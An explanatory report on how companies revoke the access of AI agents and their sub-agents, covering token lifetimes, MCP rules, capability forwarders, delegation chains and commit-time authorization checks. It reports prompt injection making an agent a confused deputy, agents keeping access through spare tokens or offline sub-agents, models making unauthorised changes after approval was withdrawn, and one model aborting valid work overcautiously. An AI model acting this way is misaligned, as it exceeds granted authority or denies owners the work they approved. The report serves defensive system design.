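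### How many calls can the agent still make?

Suppose, for example, an agent makes one call a second with a self-contained token that lasts 60 minutes. The company revokes the agent's access five minutes after the token is issued, but the resource server only checks tokens locally. The token will work for another 55 minutes, so the agent can make 55 × 60 = 3,300 more calls.

After its access is revoked, an agent that makes one call per second can make at most 300 more calls with a 5-minute token, provided that the company has also revoked the refresh token. If the server looks up the token and keeps each reply for 30 seconds, the agent can make at most 30 more. If the revocation comes at a random moment, the agent can make about half as many calls on average, or 150 with the 5-minute token and 15 with the lookup.

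The company also needs time to notice the problem. The total number of calls, counting from the agent's first unwanted one, is at most:

*N* = *r* × (*D* + *W*)

Here *r* is the number of calls per second. *D* is the time in seconds from the first unwanted call until the company revokes the agent's access, and *W* is the time from then until the resource server starts refusing the agent's calls. For a self-contained token, *W* is the time left before the token expires. For a lookup, *W* is at most the time the server keeps a reply, plus any delay in updating the issuer's own servers. For an event, *W* is the time the event takes to arrive and take effect.

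| Token and check | Calls after revocation | Total if the company takes 20 minutes to act | Total if it takes 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token, revoked at minute 5, checked locally | 3,300 | 4,500 | 3,320 |
| 5-minute token, checked locally | up to 300 | up to 1,500 | up to 320 |
| Lookup, with replies kept for 30 seconds | up to 30 | up to 1,230 | up to 50 |

If the company takes 20 minutes to act, moving from 60-minute to 5-minute tokens cuts the total by two-thirds. Adding lookups then cuts it by only another 18%, because the agent makes most of its unwanted calls before anyone tries to stop it. If an automatic monitor revokes access within 20 seconds, adding lookups cuts the total by 84%. Very fast revocation therefore helps a company much more if it also detects problems fast.

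The formula counts calls without measuring the harm they do. A single call could export the whole customer list, and none of these designs would be quick enough to prevent that. A large number of calls may also do no harm, for example if the agent reads the same file repeatedly.

South recommends limiting a credential's number of operations as well as its lifetime, because agents can do a lot in a few minutes. A credential that allows 100 operations would cap *N* at 100 however late the company noticed. But the services that accept it would have to keep a shared count, which needs much the same infrastructure as a lookup. The limit would also have to be high enough for the agent to finish its legitimate work.

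### Revoking everything a user has granted

An employee may have connected agents to a dozen services with separate authorization servers. After a security incident, the company would have to revoke access at each one. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a standard request that a security tool or the company's login service could send to each server, asking it to revoke all of a user's tokens.

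A server that accepts the request must revoke all of the user's refresh tokens and make the user log in again before it issues new ones. It should also invalidate access tokens, but Parecki treats this as optional because it may be too burdensome where tokens are self-contained. The server can report success without having invalidated the access tokens.

The success code means only that the server has accepted the request and started work. Some tokens may still be valid when the reply arrives, so a security team can't conclude from the code alone that the agent has stopped. The authorization server can send a session-revoked event when the process finishes, but Parecki makes this optional as well.

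The request identifies only a user, so if an agent holds tokens from an employee's account, revoking them also logs out the employee and stops any other agents using that account. This may be acceptable when someone has stolen the employee's password, but it is excessive when one agent has misread a bug report. An attacker who took over the security tool could also use it to lock people out, so Parecki recommends giving the tool a credential that works only for these requests.

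Parecki's draft has no formal standing at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes OAuth's standards. Version 06, from February 2026, expired at the end of August and was still the latest version in late November.

### What the Model Context Protocol requires

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), part of the July 28 rules, says that authorization servers should issue short-lived access tokens but doesn't specify a lifetime. An operator could reasonably call both five minutes and an hour short, but in the illustration above the difference was 3,000 calls.

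The rules are stricter about refresh tokens for public clients, which are programs that can't reliably keep a secret, such as an application on a user's laptop. The authorization server must replace such a program's refresh token each time the program uses it. If a thief copies the token, either the thief or the real program will eventually present one that the server has already replaced, and the server can then end the grant. This helps against theft, but an agent that keeps exchanging its tokens correctly can keep its access for as long as the authorization server allows.

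The authorization server also decides whether to issue a refresh token at all. In *OIDC-Flavored Refresh Token Guidance*, Dawson (2026) explains that MCP needed guidance on this because major clients, including Claude, Cursor and VS Code, weren't explicitly requesting refresh tokens. They couldn't tell whether a given server expected them to. Without refresh tokens, users may have to log in repeatedly, but a server that issues them to every client may give long-lived credentials to programs that can't store them safely. Under the new rules, clients can state that they support refresh tokens but mustn't assume they will get one. Dawson warns that a malicious client could also claim support, so the server may want to check more than that claim.

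*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes refresh tokens as particularly important for long-running agents. An authorization server could still limit the whole grant to the expected length of the task, so even a forgotten agent would eventually lose access.

MCP makes authorization optional, and its OAuth rules apply only to connections over the web. When the client and server run on the same computer and communicate directly, the server should instead take its credentials from its environment, for example from a settings file. Those credentials may well be long-lived API keys, and none of the times above apply to them.

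An MCP server may also need to call another service. MCP's rules forbid it from passing on the agent's token, so it uses a separate one. Revoking the agent's token at the MCP server doesn't by itself revoke the separate token, so the company may have to revoke both.

MCP's rules address token lifetime, but *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) found that A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, did not enforce expiry on its OAuth-based tokens.

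### Removing the agent's identity

South distinguishes revoking an agent's access from de-provisioning the agent, which permanently removes its identity and all its permissions. A revoked agent may still be registered with several services that trust it, and South considers this a dormant threat if someone has compromised the agent.

For example, the company might revoke all of the release agent's current tokens but forget that npm still trusts the workflow the agent uses to publish. The next time that workflow runs, npm will issue it a new short-lived token. Revoking the tokens therefore stops one publication, but the agent can publish again until the company removes the workflow from npm's settings.

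South recommends that companies treat an agent's removal like an employee's departure. An administrator deletes the agent from the central login service, which invalidates its credentials and notifies every connected service. Those services remove the agent from their access lists, and someone takes over or shuts down anything it owned. Many companies already do this for employees with SCIM, a standard for creating and deleting accounts across services. Work to extend SCIM to agents was still experimental when South wrote in October 2025. In consumer products, a user starts the process by deleting the agent or withdrawing its permissions.

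De-provisioning, which South describes as the ultimate response to a compromise, isn't necessarily faster than revocation. Notices of the deletion can arrive late, and a self-contained token issued before the deletion will still pass a local check. The company should revoke the agent's access first, then remove its identity. It may want to save the agent's records before deleting anything, since investigators will probably need them.

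### What fast revocation costs

Looking up a token adds a delay, which *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) judges acceptable in most cases in return for being able to revoke tokens at short notice. FirecREST's developers made the opposite trade-off. The delay probably matters little for agents based on large language models, because the model often takes seconds to choose an action, while a lookup usually takes a small fraction of a second.

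The load on the issuer is a bigger concern. If 1,000 agents each make one call a second, 60-minute tokens require about 1,000 renewals an hour and 5-minute tokens about 12,000. Looking up each token and keeping the reply for 30 seconds takes 120,000 requests an hour, and looking it up on every call takes 3.6 million. A resource server that downloads a status list every five minutes makes only 12 requests an hour, however many agents it serves. The issuer also has to keep a record of each token it may want to revoke, unless it issues only self-contained tokens and lets them expire.

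Fast revocation also makes every service depend on the authorization server. If that server fails for ten minutes, an agent with a fresh 60-minute token can keep working, but one with a 5-minute token will have to stop when it can't renew. A service that relies on lookups must either refuse every agent or accept tokens it can't check. Accepting them keeps the business running, but an attacker who can cut the connection to the authorization server could keep using a revoked token.

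The company can choose differently for each action. Five-minute tokens are probably good enough for reading code and writing to a branch, where the company can restore the old version. For customer emails, the mail service should look up the token before it sends each message and not reuse the result of an earlier lookup. The extra lookup per email is worthwhile because the company can't take back an email after sending it.

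## How do capability systems revoke authority, including from sub-agents?

The release agent might start one sub-agent to read the bug report and another to email customers, and each of these could start more. To withdraw the authority it granted, the company would then have to stop programs it never dealt with and may not know about. Computer scientists have worked on this problem for decades, often in systems that use capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference that names a resource and carries the right to use it in a given way.

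### Access lists and the confused deputy

Most systems use access lists instead. Each file or service has a list of users and what each may do. When a program asks for a file by name, the system checks the file's list for the user who started the program. To revoke access, the file's owner only has to delete an entry.

But to revoke access by deleting an entry from an access list, the owner has to know which entry to delete. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, observe that such lists are hard to keep accurate when programs constantly appear and disappear. In practice, systems list user accounts instead of programs, so every program a user runs gets that user's rights. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's comparison of standards, *Delegated Authority Evaluations* (2026), raises the same difficulty with agents, some of which exist for only a few seconds.

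Access lists can also lead a program to misuse its own rights on someone else's behalf. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, had permission to write anywhere in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. The directory also held the billing records. Users could name a file for debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the records.

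The user had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it held authority from two sources, Tymshare and the user, and couldn't indicate which it was using. Tymshare added a command for choosing between the two, but some programs needed more than two. With capabilities, the user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and a user who had no capability for the billing file couldn't pass one on.

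A prompt injection can turn an agent into a confused deputy. For example, someone with no right to the customer list could use a bug report to instruct the release agent, which does have that right, to send the list to an outside address. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) applies Hardy's idea of the confused deputy to an agent whose token for checking flights also lets it buy a ticket with a company card.

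Capabilities help less here than they would have helped Tymshare. The compiler would have written its debugging output using whatever capability the user supplied. An agent chooses among all the capabilities it holds, and text can influence its choice. If the release agent can both read the customer list and send email, a false instruction may still lead it to email the list. Having a sub-agent read the bug report is safer if the sub-agent can read only the report and the code. It could still give the release agent a misleading summary, but it couldn't send the list itself.

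### Switching off a forwarder

Many researchers believed that capabilities had a serious drawback because nobody could revoke them. Once a program holds a capability, no other program can remove it, and the capability alone is enough to get access. Miller and colleagues quote a 2001 paper that calls revocation "infeasible" in capability systems.

Miller and colleagues accept that the capability itself is permanent but show that the access it gives need not be. Before delegating, the release agent can create a small program called a forwarder, which stands between the sub-agent and the customer list:

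```
function make_revocable(target):
    function forward(request):
        if target is empty: refuse
        return target(request)
    function revoke():
        target = empty
    return forward, revoke
```

The release agent runs this with its own capability for the list as the target. It keeps `revoke` and gives `forward` to the sub-agent, which can use it as if it were the list. When the release agent calls `revoke`, the forwarder loses its reference to the list and refuses every later request, even though the sub-agent still holds `forward`.

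This works even if the sub-agent has shared its access. The sub-agent never held the list itself, so it could only pass on `forward`, which no longer works for anyone. The release agent doesn't need to know who received it. The sub-agent can also put a second forwarder in front of the first before sharing it, and can then cut off the next agent without losing its own access. With one more line of code, a forwarder could refuse every request except reading a single address. Passing on less authority than one holds is called attenuation.

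Miller and colleagues credit the method to Redell's 1974 doctoral thesis, *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems*. Every forwarder adds a step to each request, but the capability-based operating systems KeyKOS and EROS saved time by storing the destination of a chain of forwarders.

The objection that capability systems can't revoke access nevertheless lasted for decades. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro blame analyses that considered only how a system arranges its references and so "proved" that revocation was impossible. These analyses overlooked what a forwarder does with the requests it receives. Peter Gutmann (2015), a security researcher, was unconvinced by *Capability Myths Demolished* and wrote on a mailing list that one can demolish any myth by choosing examples carefully and proposing solutions that need not work in practice. The systems that used forwarders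 partly answer his criticism, though none became common.

Gutmann's doubt applies more strongly on the internet, where most credentials are strings of characters. Miller and colleagues concede that the old objection is correct for capabilities that work like copyable keys. A bearer token is such a key. If the release agent gives a sub-agent its own token for the customer list, the sub-agent can contact the service directly, and there is no forwarder to switch off. To have a forwarder, the company must keep the token in a gateway and make agents send their requests through the gateway. The signing service that holds the company's release key works much the same way.

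### Keeping a record of descendants

A system can delete capabilities directly if it records where each one came from. seL4, a small operating-system kernel, keeps all capabilities in its own protected memory, so programs can't copy them in secret. When a program derives a new capability from one it holds, perhaps with fewer rights, the kernel records which capability it came from. Revoking the original deletes every capability derived from it, whichever program holds it, but leaves the original in place.

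seL4 generally treats a copy of a derived capability as another child of the original. Revoking the original therefore removes all the copies, however many programs they have passed through. But a program in the middle can't delete only the copies that it handed out, as it could with a forwarder of its own.

HashiCorp Vault, a widely used program that stores secrets and issues temporary credentials, keeps a similar record for tokens. If an agent uses its token to create another, the new token normally becomes a child of the first. When an administrator revokes a token, Vault also revokes all its descendants and any temporary credentials, such as database passwords, that Vault issued to holders of these tokens. Otherwise, an agent could escape revocation by creating a spare token in advance. Vault lets some users create "orphan" tokens, which have no parent and remain valid after the creator's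 token is revoked, so the company shouldn't give an agent that right. Vault also can't disable an outside service's API key that an agent has already read using a child token.

DIF notes that OAuth token exchange (RFC 8693) offers no such guarantee. The release agent sends its token to the authorization server and receives a narrower one for the sub-agent. The new token can list who is acting for whom, but Niyikiza notes that this list is only informational when a service decides whether to allow a request. An authorization server could still revoke the whole chain, since it takes part in every exchange and can keep a record, but the company has to check whether its own server does this.

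### Narrowing a token without the issuer

With token exchange, an agent has to contact a server each time it delegates. Macaroons, a type of token introduced in 2014, avoid this because any holder can add restrictions to one without contacting the issuer.

The method uses an HMAC, a function that combines a secret with a message to produce a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the secret, or work back from the code to the secret. Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher (2026), in *CAPMAS*, use a chain of HMACs to pass authority between agents. For the customer list, the chain could look like this:

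sig₀ = HMAC(root secret, "request = 123")

sig₁ = HMAC(sig₀, "resource = customer list")

sig₂ = HMAC(sig₁, "action = read")

1. The issuer, which alone knows the root secret, gives the release agent the first line of text and sig₀.
2. The release agent adds the second restriction, using sig₀ as the secret. It gives the mail sub-agent both lines of text and sig₁, but not sig₀.
3. The mail sub-agent adds the third restriction in the same way and gives another agent all three lines and sig₂.
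4. When that agent makes a request, the issuer recomputes the chain from the root secret and the three lines. If the result matches sig₂, the text is genuine. The request must also obey every restriction.

The last agent can add further restrictions but can't remove "action = read", because that would require sig₁, which it never received and can't compute from sig₂. Veski and colleagues found that narrowing a macaroon was 30 times faster than getting a narrower token by token exchange, and that their system used up to three times less bandwidth.

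The same convenience makes revocation harder. The issuer has no record of the narrower macaroons, so it can't tell how many exist or which agents have them. It can refuse every macaroon that begins with "request = 123", but that stops every agent working on the request. The release agent could make narrower revocation possible by adding a line that names the mail sub-agent, but it would have to do this before delegating. The sub-agent couldn't remove the line, and the issuer could later refuse any macaroon containing it.

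In CAPMAS, services send macaroons to a central identity service for checking, so a company could block the macaroons there. Niyikiza's design doesn't need a central service. Each agent signs the next agent's token with its own private key, and a service can check the whole chain using only the original issuer's public key. As with self-contained OAuth tokens, a revocation may not reach the service, so Niyikiza makes expiry the "primary revocation mechanism". A token can't outlive its parent, but a 24-hour token gives its holder 24 hours of authority, however narrow that authority is. Niyikiza submitted this design to the IETF as a draft, which expired in September 2026.

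DIF compares several other formats that let an agent delegate by signing a new token itself. A service finds out about revocations differently in each:

| Format | How a service finds out that someone has revoked a token |
|---|---|
| zCaps | Whoever revokes the token notifies the service, which checks its own record at each request. |
| UCAN | The service checks a store of revocations. Operators choose how to keep it up to date. |
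| KYA-OS | The service gets a list from the issuer of every token in the chain. If it can't get a list, it treats the token as revoked. |
| dSD-JWT | The service checks a list for the first token only. Later tokens work until they expire. |

An agent can delegate offline in any of these formats, but revoking that authority always requires someone to reach a server. An agent on an isolated machine could therefore create a sub-agent that nobody outside can stop before its token expires.

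DIF advises against forbidding agents to delegate, because an agent can always share its key or carry out requests for another agent. A ban would mainly make delegation harder to see.

### Authority that needs a heartbeat

Expiry can be quick if a parent has to keep renewing its children's authority. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes one such design, Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials. A parent agent regularly issues proof that it is still running, and its children need that proof to keep their authority. If the company shuts down the parent, the proofs stop, and the children and any agents below them lose their authority without anyone having to find or message them.

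The zombie window is the period in which a child can still act after losing its parent. If services accept proofs up to 30 seconds old, a child can act for at most 30 seconds after its parent's last proof. In a longer chain, the window can grow if the service checks only the latest proof from an agent's immediate parent, because each generation can issue one more proof just before its own authority runs out. An agent three levels below the one that stopped could then act for up to 90 seconds. If the service checks every link, that agent also stops within 30 seconds.

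These limits hold only if the clocks are accurate and the parent's key is safe, since someone who stole the key could presumably keep issuing proofs. If the parent crashes by accident, everything below it also stops, so a company must choose between short windows and tolerance for brief faults. Zhu and Wang add that short-lived and heartbeat-renewed credentials work well only where the issuer controls every use and the system covers all derived credentials.

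### A sub-agent with two principals

When an agent has two parents, a heartbeat from one of them is a poor test of whether the agent should keep its authority. Suppose the engineering and support departments each authorise the same mail agent to email customers, engineering to announce releases and support to answer complaints. The mail agent passes some of its authority to a translation agent. Engineering then withdraws its grant because of the malicious bug report.

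If the system deletes everything below engineering's grant, both agents stop, and support can't answer its customers. If it leaves the mail agent running because support still authorises it, the agent might use support's grant to send the announcement that engineering wanted to stop.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, spare the agent. They treat each delegation as an arrow from the giver to the recipient. An agent keeps its authority as long as at least one unbroken path of arrows leads to it from a trusted starting point, such as the company. If *G* is the whole network and *e* is the delegation that someone withdraws, the agents that lose their authority are:

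reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ {*e*})

Here reach(*G*) is the set of agents that a path reaches, and the backslash means "without". The formula gives the agents that had a path before the withdrawal but no longer have one. If only engineering withdraws, support's path still reaches the mail agent, and through it the translation agent, so neither loses authority. If support also withdraws, both agents lose authority.

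A system can fail to revoke authority if it checks simultaneous withdrawals separately against the original network. Suppose engineering and support both withdraw. For each withdrawal, the system still finds the other department's path, so it revokes nothing, though neither department now authorises the mail agent. Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40,000 combined withdrawals on random networks and found that this shortcut left someone with authority they should have lost in about 21% of cases. Removing both arrows before looking for paths fixes the problem.

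Revocation can also fail across company boundaries. If an outside firm runs the translation agent, the company's own records may end at the mail agent, and a system that follows only those records will not revoke the translation agent's authority when it should. VERA deals with this by having each organisation sign its delegations and withdrawals. The recipient's organisation also signs a list of the delegations it has accepted, so that nobody can make an agent look unauthorised by leaving out a valid delegation.

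To test VERA, Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input, 20 times each, in LangGraph, a popular toolkit for building agents. They then simulated withdrawals, including 320 in which a shared agent still had authority from another parent. VERA spared the agent in all 320 cases, while the rule of deleting everything below the withdrawn grant spared it in none. These results follow directly from the two rules, so they show that the software works as intended but not that VERA's rule is the right one.

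Of the 47 workflow graphs that Liu and colleagues extracted from 28 open-source applications, 31 had at least one component with several parents, which gives some indication of how often the problem might arise. They examined the code without running it, so their survey can't show how often anyone would revoke just one of the grants.

VERA's rule suits a company where either department's approval is enough. If the mail agent needs approval from both, it should stop as soon as one withdraws, which requires a different formula. VERA also determines only who should lose authority, not how to notify services of a withdrawal.

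Letting the mail agent keep its permission also leaves it in the same position as Tymshare's compiler. It has the same permission from two sources and can't indicate which one it is using. Hardy's solution would help here too. Each department could give the mail agent a separate capability, and the agent would have to choose which one to use for each email. If engineering revoked the capability it had granted, the one from support would still work. If support's capability covered only replies to customers with open complaints, the mail agent couldn't use it to announce a release.

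### Remembering who authorised whom

To revoke authority correctly, a system has to know where each agent's access came from as well as who has access now. *ResidualAuth* gives the example of an organisation that authorises a manager agent, which then authorises another agent to export data. If the organisation revokes the manager's grant, the export agent should lose access too, unless the organisation has also authorised it directly. A list of permissions from before the revocation would be the same in either case, so the system couldn't tell from it whether to remove the export agent's access.

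The number of such hidden differences grows quickly with the number of agents. With 10 agents, there can be 45 optional grants that don't affect who has access now but could affect who has it after a revocation. This means 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, possible sets of grants give the same access today. Ordinary software can easily record which set applies, using one bit per optional grant. A language model that tracks permissions in its own notes may do much worse.

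The study tested models on pairs of cases that had the same current permissions, the same revocation and the same question, but opposite correct answers. A model scored only if it got both cases right. GPT-5.6 answered 30 of 32 pairs correctly when given the full history and none when given a short extract. The extracts left out who granted what, which made them identical within each pair, so no model could have told the cases apart. The score of zero therefore reflects missing information rather than poor reasoning.

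In a harder test, two open-weight models, Qwen and Gemma, had to keep their own notes as events arrived, using at most 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text). With these notes, Qwen answered 57 of 96 pairs correctly and Gemma 61. With an exact record of the grants instead, Qwen answered 94 correctly and Gemma 88. The exact record also fit within 1,024 tokens, so lack of space doesn't explain the difference. Some notes left out a grant that another depended on, and the models sometimes gave wrong answers even from adequate notes.

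The researchers also tested Qwen under two arrangements, and it attempted eight unauthorized actions in each. In the first, its proposed actions took effect regardless of the authorization record, so all eight went through. In the second, a separate program checked each action against the record first, and none took effect. These were artificial cases with few models, but they give a company good reason to keep its authorization records in ordinary software and check them before each action.

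### Withdrawing access when a subtask ends

Even a system with perfect records can't revoke a grant until someone decides that the agent no longer needs it. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) is named after the access that an agent keeps once the subtask that required it has ended. PORTICO, a system that sits between a coding agent and its tools, withdraws such access automatically. It follows a written contract that sets out what the agent may use at the start, what it may request later, and when each grant ends.

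In Santos-Grueiro's main example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to one file and carry the change over to another:

1. The agent begins with access to the first file and its tests.
2. It requests access to the second file. The contract allows this, so PORTICO issues handles, which are references that work only for that file and that grant.
3. The agent uses the handles to read and edit the second file.
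4. PORTICO runs the tests. When they pass, it withdraws the handles.
5. The agent tries to use an old handle, and PORTICO refuses.

PORTICO ends a grant based on events the model doesn't control, such as the result of a test that PORTICO itself started. The agent therefore can't extend its access by claiming it is still working, or end a grant by claiming to have finished. After a grant ends, the agent may still remember a file's name, but it needs a new grant to open the file.

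Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same grants at the same points but never withdrew them. In ten runs, an agent tried to reread a file after its grant had ended. PORTICO rejected all ten attempts, while the non-revoking version allowed them. In six further cases, a model received instructions to reuse an old handle to change a file, alter version control data or contact an outside server. All six actions took effect without revocation, and none did with PORTICO. A third version, which kept showing the model a wide range of options but checked each handle before use, also blocked all six. The protection therefore seems to come from the check, whether or not the model can see the options.

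These are small tests, and a system that never withdraws grants was bound to let agents reuse them. The tests show that the mechanism works, but they don't measure how often lingering access causes harm. In 14 tasks on real Python projects, agents stayed within the contract under every arrangement, including full access. Agents also finished fewer tasks with revocation. In a separate set of 42 runs, they finished 31 tasks with PORTICO and all 42 without revocation. Some contracts ended a grant too early or gave the agent no way to renew it, and some models didn't ask for a new one.

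PORTICO's guarantees also depend on every tool call passing through it and on PORTICO correctly identifying what each call will do. These conditions are hard to meet for a coding agent, because a single shell command can change many files or contact another computer. PORTICO refuses commands it can't classify unless someone approves them, but it can't stop a program that reaches the network by another route.

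In these tests, PORTICO handled one request at a time, so it could process the end of a grant before considering the next request. Santos-Grueiro warns that a system handling several requests at once would have to check each handle again immediately before the action takes effect. Otherwise, an action approved just before the grant ended could still go ahead afterward.

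## Why can an action take effect after authority has been withdrawn?

Most services handle many requests at once, and a company usually keeps its approvals, test results and published packages in separate systems. A revocation can therefore succeed in one system while another carries out the action the company wanted to stop. This can happen even when the revocation takes effect immediately, without the delays that affect OAuth tokens. PORTICO avoided this problem by handling one request at a time.

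### From approval to publication

Suppose the release agent has fixed the bug, and the company publishes its packages through a service of its own. The afternoon might go like this:

1. At 2:00, the release manager approves the publication of one file as version 4.2. An approval service records the decision.
2. At 2:05, the agent reads the approval and starts to prepare its request.
3. At 2:09, the manager learns that the bug report contained hidden instructions and withdraws the approval.
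4. At 2:10, the agent sends the request. The publishing service confirms that the agent's token is valid, that the file is the one that passed the tests, and that nobody has used the version number. It publishes the release.

At 2:10, the token, the file and the version number were all correct, so they passed their checks. Only the approval had been withdrawn, and the publishing service didn't check it. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error, because the agent checked the approval at 2:05 and relied on it at 2:10.

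Reading the approval again just before publishing shortens the gap but doesn't close it, because the manager can still withdraw the approval after the second reading. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro tested this with an approval service and a separate service that held support tickets. A second reading stopped changes whose approval had already been withdrawn. But when the approval was withdrawn after the second reading, the change went through in all 15 runs. Checking only that the ticket hadn't changed didn't stop the change in either case.

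An approval can also fail without anyone withdrawing it. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories about flaws, all since fixed, in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval had never covered, such as running a command with different arguments from the ones the user saw. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after something it depended on had changed. For example, a user approved a script, and the product ran it after someone had rewritten it. Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw, so they don't measure how common the problem is across products.

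### One complete justification

Santos-Grueiro proposes a rule called commit-time authorization. At the commit point, at least one complete and current justification must cover the exact effect that the service is about to produce. A justification has five parts:

| Part | What it has to show | In the release example |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | The owner currently permits this exact effect. | The manager's approval to publish this file as version 4.2 |
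| Premises | The facts behind the approval still hold. | Nobody has changed the release branch since the manager looked at it. |
| Dependencies | Earlier steps have finished. | The tests have passed. |
| Binding | The request matches what the owner approved. | Same file, same package, same version number |
| Eligibility | The route to the effect is still open. | The company hasn't cancelled this run of the agent. |

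A policy can leave out premises, dependencies or eligibility where they don't matter, but it always needs a grant and a binding. In symbols, let *c* be the effect, and let *J* be a justification made up of a grant *g*, premises *P*, dependencies *O*, a binding *b* and eligibility *e*. Then, slightly simplified:

Valid(*J*, *c*) = Live(*g*, *c*) ∧ Current(*P*) ∧ Ready(*O*) ∧ Bound(*b*, *c*) ∧ Eligible(*e*) ∧ Coherent(*J*)

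The sign ∧ means "and". The full definition adds that each part must come from a service trusted to supply it. If 𝒞 is the set of justifications on offer, the service may produce the effect only if:

∃*J* ∈ 𝒞 such that Valid(*J*, *c*)

An action can take effect after an approval is withdrawn if at least one justification in the set passes every test. For example, if the first manager withdraws approval for a publication but a second manager has separately approved it, the publication can still go ahead.

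The last condition, Coherent(*J*), requires all the parts to belong to the same justification. Without it, a service can put together an approval that nobody gave. Santos-Grueiro shows this with two approvals to change a ticket, and the same thing could happen with the company's announcement to customers. Suppose the manager approves sending it when the customer list is at version 7. Support then adds 400 customers, which makes version 8, and the manager approves sending the announcement to the new list. After learning that some of the new customers have asked not to get such messages, the manager withdraws the second approval, but nobody remembers to withdraw the first.

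| | Still in force? | Given for the current list? |
|---|---|---|
| First approval | Yes | No, for version 7 |
| Second approval | No, withdrawn | Yes, for version 8 |

Suppose a mail service checks separately whether an approval to send the announcement is in force and whether an approval matches the current list. The first approval passes the first check, and the second approval passes the second. Nobody has forged anything and both results are correct, but the service emails all the customers on version 8 even though the manager has withdrawn the only approval for that list.

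The service has checked that each part is supplied by some approval, when it needed to check that a single approval supplies every part. To enforce this, Santos-Grueiro has each service sign its claim together with an identifier for the justification it belongs to, and the check rejects claims whose identifiers don't match. When this check was removed in a test, the unauthorised change went through. However, this kind of mixing has appeared only in cases built to demonstrate it, and none of the 17 advisories involves it.

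### Joining the check to the effect

Even a correct check can fail to stop an action if the approval can be withdrawn between the check and the effect. The service therefore has to do both in one indivisible step. This is routine if a single database holds the approval and the record to be changed. The database locks both, checks the approval, makes the change and then releases the lock. A withdrawal can't fall between the check and the change, so it either prevents the change or comes after it has been made.

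Two separate services can't share a lock as easily, so the approval service issues a single-use permit (the reservation described earlier). The publishing service uses up the permit in the same step as it publishes. If the permit lasts for a time τ and each service's clock is within ε of the true time, the publication can happen at most τ + 2ε after the permit was issued. With a one-second permit and clocks accurate to within a millisecond, the limit is 1.002 seconds.

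Santos-Grueiro accepts that a withdrawal can't stop the release during that second, and notes that immediate revocation would need either revocable permits or a commit that both services take part in. In the tests with separate services, the withdrawal always came before the permit was issued. Only simulations covered a withdrawal while a permit was outstanding.

CommitGate, the program that selects a complete justification, added an average of 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the initial check, and less than a millisecond to the whole process, which took 47 to 57 milliseconds. These figures compare CommitGate with a simpler program that made the same decisions and used the same permits. For a company with no approval check, the added delay would be more than a millisecond, because it would also need the permits and the extra messages between services.

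Competition for the same record is a bigger drawback than the delay. When 16 requests to change one record arrived together, only one succeeded, because the first change gave the record a new version number and the other 15 permits were for the old one. This is correct behaviour, but agents working on a busy record would have to ask for approval repeatedly.

### Do agents notice that their authority has gone?

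A capable agent might avoid the problem by watching for changes itself. Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks that ended in a lasting change, such as updating a ticket. The instructions allowed the change only while the approval and the conditions it was given under still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on. Depending on the run, the agent got no notice, got a factual notice along with the result of its preparation, or had a tool for checking the status. The service did not check authority.

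For each model and condition, the table gives the number of runs out of 36 in which the agent completed the task through an unauthorised change. Anthropic's service declined some of Fable's requests under its cybersecurity rules, so Fable's figures cover only the runs it answered.

| Model | No notice | Notice | Status tool | Runs in which the agent used the tool after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
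| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 | 0 |

The three stronger models almost always obeyed the rule when they knew that it applied, so the high numbers in the first column aren't evidence of defiance. In 22 of the 36 runs, the agent could not have discovered the change, so any completion was bound to be unauthorised. In the other 14, it could have found out by rereading the record, but GPT-5.6 Sol still made an unauthorised change in 8 of them and Sonnet in 9.

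The notice could not have prevented 12 of Qwen's 15 failures in this condition, because Qwen had sent the change together with the preparation, before a notice could arrive. In 22 pairs of runs where the notice did arrive first, Qwen's unauthorised completions fell from 14 to 3.

The status tool helped only when the model used it. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always did, while Sonnet used it in a third of its runs. A company that relies on its agent to check is relying on behavior that varies by model and may well change with the next version.

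Models can also be too cautious. In a simpler test, models could only commit or abort, and a flag showed when a required fact was out of date. Of the 215 flagged actions, Sonnet and Gemma committed none, GPT-5.6 Sol committed 4, and Qwen committed 207. But GPT-5.6 Sol also aborted all 54 runs in which nothing was wrong, requesting a fresh check that the test didn't allow. Its low figure therefore reflects a general tendency to abort more than good judgment about the flag.

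An agent that always checks its authority before acting may still not get the chance. LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, can pause a tool call until a person approves it, then carry out the call without giving the model another turn. Santos-Grueiro changed the facts between the approval and the action, and all 28 pending changes went ahead without authority. With checks added both before the tool and in the ticket service, none did.

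#### The coding tasks

GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet also did the Requests tasks described earlier in a version where the approval was silently withdrawn after they had read it. All 12 publications went through when the release service checked only that the code and its destination were as expected, and none did when it also checked the approval. None of the agents checked the approval's status before first trying to publish.

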